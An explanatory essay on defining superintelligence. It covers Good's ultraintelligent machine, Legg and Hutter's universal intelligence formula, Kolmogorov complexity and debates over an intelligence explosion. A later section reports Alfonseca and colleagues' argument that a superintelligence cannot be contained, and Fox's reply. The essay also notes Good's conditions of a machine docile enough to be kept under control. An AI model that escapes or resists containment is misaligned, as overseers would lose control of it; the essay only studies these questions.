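# How superintelligence is defined: Good's ultraintelligent machine and Legg's measure of intelligence across environments

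## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence means an intellect far above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers roughly agree on that, but they disagree about which tasks count and which humans the machine has to beat. Many current definitions draw on two older ones. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program, and an environment is whatever the agent acts on. Good's definition sets a threshold that a machine either meets or does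 not, while Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score without mentioning people or specifying a score at which superintelligence begins.

A forecaster needs to know which of these a question is about. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a machine that outdoes every living mathematician and programmer but is worse than a teenager at planning a house move. A forecast that Good's machine would exist by 2030 would then be wrong, but a forecast that machines would overtake people on average across tasks may well be right. Current usage also distinguishes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) from *artificial superintelligence* (ASI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that outperforms large groups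 of human experts on virtually all tasks. A reader can therefore infer little about the date for ASI from a date for AGI in this sense.

In legislation, the wording of the definition determines who breaks the law. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to AI systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and to any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the definition includes systems that only "match" human performance, the ban would start at about human level, where Genewein and colleagues place AGI. A company could therefore break it with a machine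 far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

President Donald Trump gave the word another use that same week. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", as Roll Call reported. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported for Axios that day that the plan extended to official documents. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out in Defense One that the new name was already a technical term. A week later Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing, as far as the law allows.

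The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The U.S. Code (2024) defines that as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A film-recommendation service fits the description. Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, also concludes that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the range of technologies covered. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a separate statutory definition that would reflect what the newest systems can do. Since that autumn, the same word may refer in Washington to either a film recommender or a machine that a senator wants to outlaw.

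### Four choices

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to make four choices, and many people make some of them without noticing.

A definition of superintelligence can set a threshold that a machine must pass, supply a scale for measuring intelligence, or do both. Good set a threshold, while Legg and Hutter supplied a scale. An author can also mark a threshold on a scale, as doctors do when they call a temperature above 38 degrees a fever. Genewein and colleagues do this loosely. They decline to fix the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin because they treat intelligence as a continuum. For their purposes, it is enough that there is a wide gap between the two.

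A definition can also measure intelligence relative to humans or on an absolute scale. IQ is relative to humans. Psychologists originally computed it by dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern scores give a person's position in a population whose mean is 100. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure for machines because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because every advance in technology would change the population of machines being compared.

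An author who defines superintelligence by comparison with people has to say whether that means the median adult, the best specialist in each field, or a whole research institute. The standard also rises over time, as better tools and textbooks let people do more. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues note, humans could reach any bar by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. They exclude that reading and tie their AGI bar to the individual performance of today's humans. Choosing between a human-relative and an absolute standard is separate from choosing between a threshold and a scale. IQ, for example, is a human-relative scale, while a badge for swimming 25 metres is an absolute threshold.

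A definition of superintelligence also has to settle how to combine performance on many tasks into one verdict. Good's definition requires the machine to beat humans at every task, while Legg and Hutter add up its scores, giving some more weight than others. The difference matters most for a *jagged* machine, one far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A single weak task disqualifies such a machine under Good's rule but only lowers its average under Legg and Hutter's. However, someone has to choose the weights for an average. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different abilities a fundamental problem even in human testing, where one test emphasizes logical puzzles and another language, and where cultures differ in the abilities they value. Many authors choose a standard between "every task" and an average. Genewein and colleagues use "virtually all", and Sanders and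 Casar use "a broad range".

Last, a definition has to settle whether intelligence is what a system can do now or how well it can learn. A tourist with a good phrasebook may order dinner better than a child who moved to the country last week, but a year later the child will probably speak the language better. Standard intelligence tests are *static*, meaning they measure knowledge and the ability to solve one-off problems. In a *dynamic* test, the examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt, and measures how fast the person improves. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and attribute disagreement about the answer to time scale. A person who solves a hard problem at once may have met it before, while a person with unlimited time may solve it by blind trial and error, which takes little intelligence. They conclude that intelligence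 is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

In AI, a developer trains a model once on a large body of data and then puts it to use. The choice is whether to score the finished model or to score how well the learning procedure that produced it would do if it started from nothing. Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing a trained language model with an ideal learner that has not seen the same data.

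### Agent, environment and reward

To score an agent across many tasks, Legg and Hutter needed to describe every task, from chess to running a household, in the same terms. They took their framework from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The observation is whatever the agent perceives of its situation. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing at its goal.

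In Legg and Hutter's definition, the agent learns its goal through rewards, much as an animal does in training. A designer could build the goal into the agent, but then the agent's goal could never change. Explaining the goal in words works badly with a cat or a dog, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every agent understands language. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward, so the goal is part of the environment. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore two different environments, even though the pieces move in the same way in both.

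Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a coin game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the guess is the action. The coins and the payout make up the environment, the way the coins fall is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each other result a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average, and a player who always guesses two earns 25 cents. If each coin instead lands heads more than two times in three, two heads becomes the most likely result, and a player who keeps count will eventually notice and switch to guessing two.

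A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess one for twenty rounds, then guess whatever has come up most often". A policy may involve chance, so Legg and Hutter write it as a probability. With o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions,

$$\pi(a_2 \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2)$$

is the probability that the agent takes the action a₂ after the history to the right of the bar. They describe the environment in the same way, with the letter μ for the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history. What goes on inside the agent plays no part. A neural network and an enormous lookup table with the same policy are the same agent for this purpose, and a person pressing buttons on a keyboard has a policy too.

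A definition that measures intelligence by reward also has to settle how to weigh present performance against learning, which depends on how much later rewards count relative to early ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads 936 to 900.

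### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

An average over environments needs weights, and Legg and Hutter base theirs on how simple each environment is. That requires a measure of simplicity that applies to anything a computer can produce, and they define this measure in terms of programs.

A program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a computer can carry out. A pocket calculator does one job, but a *universal computer* can do the job of any other computer given a suitable program, which is why a laptop can run games made for a 1980s console. Theorists work with the universal Turing machine, an idealised version that never runs out of memory. A program on such a machine can represent an environment by taking the history so far and computing the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The environment may still behave randomly. No program can predict a series of fair coin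 tosses, but a very short one can compute that heads has probability one half each time.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, compares two strings of 32 digits:

- 01010101010101010101010101010101
- 11001000011000011101111011101100

"16 repetitions of 01" describes the regular string completely. The irregular one presumably has no description shorter than the string itself. In symbols, the complexity K of a string x is

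$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where U is a fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*, p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits, and U(p) = x means that the machine outputs x when it runs p. The saving grows with the length of a regular string. A trillion 0s would fill a library, yet a program of a few dozen bits' worth of counting and a short loop prints them all.

Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than ten bits, a program must have at most n − 11 bits, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ such programs. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much. A string that looks random may still have a short program. The binary digits of pi look random, for example, but a short program can print as many of them as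 anyone wants. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every string, because it would have to try all the shorter programs, some of which run forever, and no method can always tell which. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore *incomputable*. A researcher who finds a program for a string knows that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but in general cannot rule out a shorter program.

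The length of the shortest program also depends on the reference machine. Any other universal computer can imitate U by running some program q, and q followed by any program for U gives the same output as that program gives on U. Legg and Hutter conclude that switching from U to the other computer raises the complexity of any string by at most the length of q. A thousand-bit q hardly matters for an object whose complexity runs to millions of bits, but it would be about thirty times as long as one of Hutter's 32-digit strings.

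An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with such a rich set of relations between actions and observations that only a long program can describe it. The reward there is always the maximum, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result. By contrast, the rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but people spend their lives learning to play it well.

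## Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good gave the definition one sentence and spent most of the paper on how brains store meaning, so readers have had to work out the definition's implications themselves.

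Write s(x, a) for how well x does at activity a. A machine M is then ultraintelligent if

$$\text{for every activity } a \text{ and every person } p:\quad s(M,a) \gg s(p,a)$$

where ≫ means "is far greater than". Beating every person at an activity is the same as beating the best person at it. So the machine has to be far better at chess than the world champion, far better at proofs than the best mathematician, and so on through whatever else counts.

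The wording also allows a weaker reading. "All the intellectual activities" of a man could be a package, and the machine might only need a much better package than any one person has. Suppose that "far" means at least twice as good, and take three people and a machine with these invented scores:

| | Chess | Proofs | Poetry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 90 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Mathematician | 20 | 90 | 10 | 120 |
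| Poet | 10 | 10 | 90 | 110 |
| Machine | 85 | 85 | 85 | 255 |

The machine's total is more than double anyone else's, so it qualifies if Good's definition compares all activities taken together. It doesn't qualify if the definition compares each activity separately, because each of the three specialists still beats it at one. Good's next sentence depends on this second, stricter reading. He argues that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at that too. This doesn't follow from the first reading, because a machine with a higher total could still be worse than a person at designing machines.

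The phrase "any man however clever" is also ambiguous. It compares the machine with one person at a time but doesn't specify whether that person may use a computer. A mathematician with a computer is harder to surpass than one without, and Good expected the best intellectual feats before ultraintelligence to come from people and machines working in very close partnership. It is unclear, too, whether "however clever" means the cleverest person alive or the cleverest person there could be.

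The paper does not list "all the intellectual activities", but besides machine design it mentions chess, translation, teaching, and writing fine prose and poetry. Some restriction on which activities count seems necessary. A careful ten-year-old never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can far surpass her at it, and if the game counts as an intellectual activity, no ultraintelligent machine is possible. Good did not always apply his definition strictly. He noted an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one and remarked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent, although his definition would require them to beat people at designing machines.

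Good gives no unit for "far", and his paper gives only hints about what kind of superiority matters. He thought a chess program that beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap would have won a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so that memorised openings would not help. Speed alone did not impress him either. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined machines that write music and poetry very fast but without inspiration "by gifted human standards", and treated them as a disappointing outcome.

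Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by what it "can" do, so a machine with the required ability still qualifies if it refuses to work or its owners keep it switched off.

### The idea before 1965

Good described an intelligence explosion before he used the term "ultraintelligent machine". He gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, mainly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it, he argued that once engineers have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point. Machines will take over every problem of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending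 on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that there would be little time between having no very good machines and having many exceedingly good ones. He valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that period and give people a chance to adapt.

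The lecture defines learning but not intelligence. Good proposed that an organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. "Learning of type II" improves the method of making those changes, and there are higher types. He thought engineers might not need an accurate account of intelligence, because they might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. He did want a measure of simplicity. He thought the initial probability of a hypothesis should depend on how simple and cogent it is, and that a machine should favour simple hypotheses. Nearly fifty years later, Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight in their measure of intelligence.

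By 1962 Good had proposed a way to build an ultraintelligent machine. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and match the baby Newton or better with "a further small percentage increase in cost". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The resulting "explosive development in science" would be far faster than any earlier development in any science.

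Good also took the possibility of being wrong most seriously in this essay. He considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large, and in that case the best hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. In a more cautious note at the end of the essay, the editor suggested that some problems, such as psychical research, may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

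Good's standard for the machine became more demanding with each text. In 1959 the machine had to be good enough to design a better one, in 1962 it had to match Newton, and in 1965 it had to far surpass everyone at everything. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require the 1965 standard, because it relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was brilliant at designing computers but bad at poetry could start an explosion without being ultraintelligent.

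### Price, value and learning

B. V. Bowden told British television viewers in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, a machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent, though he offered no calculation for this. Newton's brain cannot have taken many more resources to grow than anyone else's, which perhaps makes the guess less strange. But Newton did not far surpass every poet and lawyer of his day at their own work, so the step from genius to ultraintelligence could be much more expensive than the step from ordinary intellect to genius.

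Good based his estimate of how much to spend on an ultraintelligent machine on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that the value could be negative, since the machine might instead make people redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, on building it. On these figures, the investment breaks even if the chance of success is one in a billion. The megakeynes does not specify how far the machine must surpass people intellectually. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It later calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough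 to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once. It would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. While discussing how to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, Good mentions that people sometimes define intelligence as "the ability to adapt to new circumstances". That is close to the idea Legg and Hutter later formalised, but Good did not include it in his own definition, which requires an ultraintelligent machine to outperform people whether it learned to do so or its designers built in everything from the start.

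### From one better machine to an explosion

Good packed the explosion argument into one long sentence. Spelled out, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
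5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The definition implies that the machine could design better machines than any person could, because machine design is an intellectual activity. The definition also guarantees room to improve on human designs, because if human designers had already reached the limit of what is possible, nothing could far surpass them and no machine would qualify.

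Showing that the machine could design something better than itself requires a further assumption, such as that people designed it. In that case it is no better than the best machine people can design, and since it can design a better machine than that, it can design one better than itself. But Good compared the machine with one person at a time, whereas large teams design real computers, and a machine that outdoes each engineer individually may not outdo all of them together.

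Good's definition compares machines only with people, never with one another, so it doesn't establish whether improvement continues beyond the first successor. If the ultraintelligent machine is M₁ and its improved successor is M₂, M₂ might be better than M₁ at medicine, law and physics but no better at designing machines, in which case the series ends with M₂. Even if the series continues, the definition allows the total improvement to be small or very large. If M₂ is 10% more intelligent than M₁ and each later gain is half the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than M₁. If every gain is 10%, the hundredth successor is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as M₁.

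### Chalmers's version of the argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the missing premises explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Each claim holds only in the absence of *defeaters*, such as a disaster, a ban, or a machine that is not motivated to build its successor. Good had also worried about a machine like that, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

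Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The brain also appears to be a machine, which engineers could in principle simulate.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make the AI, because improving some methods does not produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses, and a more accurate simulation of a brain still only matches the original brain. Programs and learning procedures can usually be improved, and Chalmers thinks AI will probably come from a method of that kind or from one that soon leads to it.

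The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's own reasoning. Chalmers takes the margin by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator and supposes that every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much. If the margin is 10%, the series passes a hundred times human intelligence at the 49th step, so the pattern only has to continue for a limited time. For it to continue that long, Chalmers needs what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good left this premise out. Chalmers says it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

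Good's missing unit creates another difficulty, because whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale. A quantity that doubles every year rises ever more steeply on an ordinary scale but in a straight line on a logarithmic one. Chalmers accepts that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuition. This is reasonable, but intuition is of little help in judging machines a thousand times as intelligent as Newton.

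He also gives a version for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, as programming ability might if better programmers write better programming machines, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. If programming ability explodes, whatever depends on it explodes too, perhaps including scientific ability, though happiness might not. This version drops Good's requirement that the machine be superior at everything, so it suits a machine with uneven abilities.

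### Would the growth continue?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human-level general intelligence. He disputes the claim that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Fast growth also tends to stop. World population had been growing at an accelerating rate when a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

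Thorstad calls the growth claim extraordinary and says it needs equally strong evidence. He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If engineers can cut nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time to almost nothing but can't reduce the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms also constrain growth.

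Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in rating. This evidence is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites proponents of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that shows exponential growth, and the odds of winning are one candidate. Those odds may not measure intelligence, though, and Good's word "far" does not settle the question.

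Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is more damaging. Chalmers had supported the thesis by citing the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who did not. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. These objections do not count against the possibility of an ultraintelligent machine. Thorstad allows that research can carry AI some way past its present level, and the machine could exist without an intelligence explosion following.

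The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, replied in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. For the strong version, they offer evidence from progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

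A stripped-down model of this kind shows where the disagreement lies. Let A be effective computing power, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose that the research effort AI systems can supply grows as A to the power γ, and that the effort needed for each further percentage gain grows as A to the power β. The growth rate g of A is then

$$g \propto A^{\gamma - \beta}$$

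If ideas become harder to find, β is greater than zero. Growth still accelerates as long as γ is larger than β, because the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research, but it slows if β is larger. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion on their own.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson set γ at about 1, which means that twice the effective computing power gives twice the research effort. In an online exchange about a draft, a critic objected that two copies of one AI lack the different training and ideas that two researchers bring. Kirk-Giannini answered with Ava, an imaginary star researcher. Copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker researchers. The critic granted that a few Avas would help in proportion to their number but thought that a company staffed entirely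 by Avas would have all her blind spots. That seems right and suggests that γ falls as the number of copies grows. Even so, acceleration requires only that γ stay above β.

The time each generation takes also matters. Chalmers describes an extreme case in which every new machine is 10% more intelligent and works twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. He notes that physics would prevent this. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also focuses on this *generation time* and predicts that faster-than-exponential growth will end when it can shrink no further. Training runs and chip manufacturing still take time, and at some point they stop getting shorter.

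### Deciding which machines qualify

Even with an agreed list of activities and a unit for "far", it might be impossible to tell which machines meet the definition. Some computer scientists have argued this from the *halting problem*, which also makes Kolmogorov complexity incomputable. Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, used this result to argue that nobody can guarantee containment of a superintelligence in general, even with a perfectly reliable set of control strategies written in a precise programming language.

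A similar argument seems to apply to ultraintelligence itself. Suppose a checker could correctly report whether any program was ultraintelligent, and let M be an ultraintelligent program. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, discards the result and then behaves exactly like M. If Q stops, the new program gives all of M's answers and so is ultraintelligent. If Q runs for ever, the new program never outputs anything and so is not ultraintelligent. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether Q stops. No procedure can do that for every Q, so no such checker exists. *Rice's theorem* generalises this reasoning to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, unless all programs have the property or none do.

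The physicist Matthew Fox argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that this reasoning fails for Good's machine. He restates Good's definition as a condition on programs, that a program's intelligence must far surpass every human's in every intellectual domain. Some of those domains involve speed, such as bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or so per game. If Q stops after a billion years, the combined program takes that long to make its first move, so it is not ultraintelligent even though it gives the same answers as M. On this view, ultraintelligence depends on how a program works as well as on its outputs, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox concludes that superintelligence "may well be decidable". The question remains open, because he presents the time limit as a conjecture and also proves that some properties that depend on a program's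 inner workings are undecidable. Chalmers's convention that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence would make Fox's argument harder to use.

An undecidability proof would have a limited scope. As Fox points out, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but it does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. Engineers also choose which programs to build, so they could try to design a machine they can prove things about. And if they replace "all the intellectual activities" with a finite list of tasks, each with a time limit and a required margin over the best human result, a general procedure does exist. They can run the machine on every task, stop it when time is up, and compare the scores.

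## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence across environments

Good compared his machine with people but gave no unit for the comparison. Legg and Hutter wanted a unit that would apply to a fly or a learning algorithm as readily as to a person. Their definition, in words, is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter present their definition as a distillation of earlier definitions. Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists some 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments.

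The word "agent" lets the definition apply to more than people. "Achieve goals" makes success part of intelligence without specifying a goal. The psychologist Robert Sternberg had similarly defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life, whether that is good grades or basketball. "A wide range of environments" implies learning, which the definition doesn't mention. An agent that knew its environment completely would have nothing to learn, but one that has to cope with many unfamiliar environments must learn quickly to do well. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, had written of the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances, and W. V. Bingham of the ability to solve new problems.

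Legg and Hutter's definition also omits reasoning, planning and abstract thought, which a statement signed by 52 experts had listed as parts of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. They don't specify which capacities an agent needs, because a machine might succeed by means that people lack.

Legg and Hutter found problems with some of the definitions they collected. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon's definition included the knowledge a person possesses, which made them ask whether a library is intelligent. Several AI researchers had included efficiency in their definitions, but Legg and Hutter left it out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just for having a smaller brain.

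The survey shows that Legg and Hutter's definition is mainstream, but it can't show that the definition is correct, and they accept that no definition is objectively correct. David Fogel had already expressed the idea in 1995, when he wrote that any system is intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". Hutter had earlier designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, and a way of ranking agents that put AIXI at the top. Legg and Hutter say that they originally derived their formula from that ranking. The survey therefore serves largely as an argument for calling what the formula measures "intelligence".

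### Why IQ would not do

Legg and Hutter's preference for an absolute measure over a relative one like IQ matters most at the top of the scale. On the bell curve that IQ tests assume, with the usual American standard deviation of 15 points, about one person in eight billion scores above 195, which is roughly one person on Earth. Beyond that point there is nobody left to rank a machine against, so a relative measure couldn't distinguish a machine that outdid everyone from one a thousand times better.

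Biology doesn't supply a good absolute measure either. Legg and Hutter remark that if the standard were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Legg told the French journalist Fievet that he and Hutter were treating intelligence as a more global concept, of which human intelligence is one specific case (*Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, 2005).

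### From the sentence to the formula

Legg and Hutter define "a wide range of environments" as all *computable* environments, meaning those that a program can represent. They decided against allowing environments that follow any probability rule because most such rules have no finite description. Environments that follow those rules couldn't be used in a test, and they contain little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments include chess, a simulated storm and a randomly tossed coin, and there is no limit to how complex they can be.

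The breadth of this class of environments reflects the importance Legg and Hutter gave to adaptability, which they saw as one of the most important differences between people and the AI systems of 2007. If the rules of chess changed, they write, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it collects there. Without some restriction, that total could be infinite. In the coin game described earlier, the player can win a dollar a round forever. An agent that always guesses one head and an agent that always guesses two would therefore both win an infinite total, even though one head is the better guess.

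The usual remedy is to *discount* later rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. In effect, the agent looks about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object that, whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence with no settings to adjust, and someone would have to choose the discount factor.

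They chose instead to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones. In the earlier example, the quick agent earns 0.9 in every round, while the explorer averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and earns 1.0 after that. Suppose one environment shrinks its payments by 1% a round and another by 0.1%, both scaled so that a perfect agent would collect 1 in all. The quick agent collects 0.90 in either, while the explorer collects 0.56 in the first and 0.94 in the second. Both environments are in the class, as is every other computable payment schedule. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) concludes that the class in effect represents every possible preference between early and late rewards.

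Many environments involve chance, and an agent may also act at random. The *value* V of an agent π in an environment μ is therefore its average total reward over all the ways their interaction could go, each weighted by its probability:

$$V(\pi,\mu)=\mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right)\le 1$$

Here rᵢ is the reward in round i, and **E** is the expected value. Suppose the coin game pays up to 50 cents in the first round and the maximum halves each round after that, so a player can win at most a dollar. With fair coins, always guessing one head has a value of 0.5, and always guessing two has a value of 0.25.

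The last step is to combine the values from all the environments into one number. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity, however small each weight was. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, and they justify this from the agent's point of view. An agent has only its history to go on, and many environments fit the same history. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula

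$$2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. People prefer the simpler rule, in line with *Occam's razor*, the principle that among explanations that fit the evidence, one should prefer the simplest. Intelligence tests count that answer as correct.

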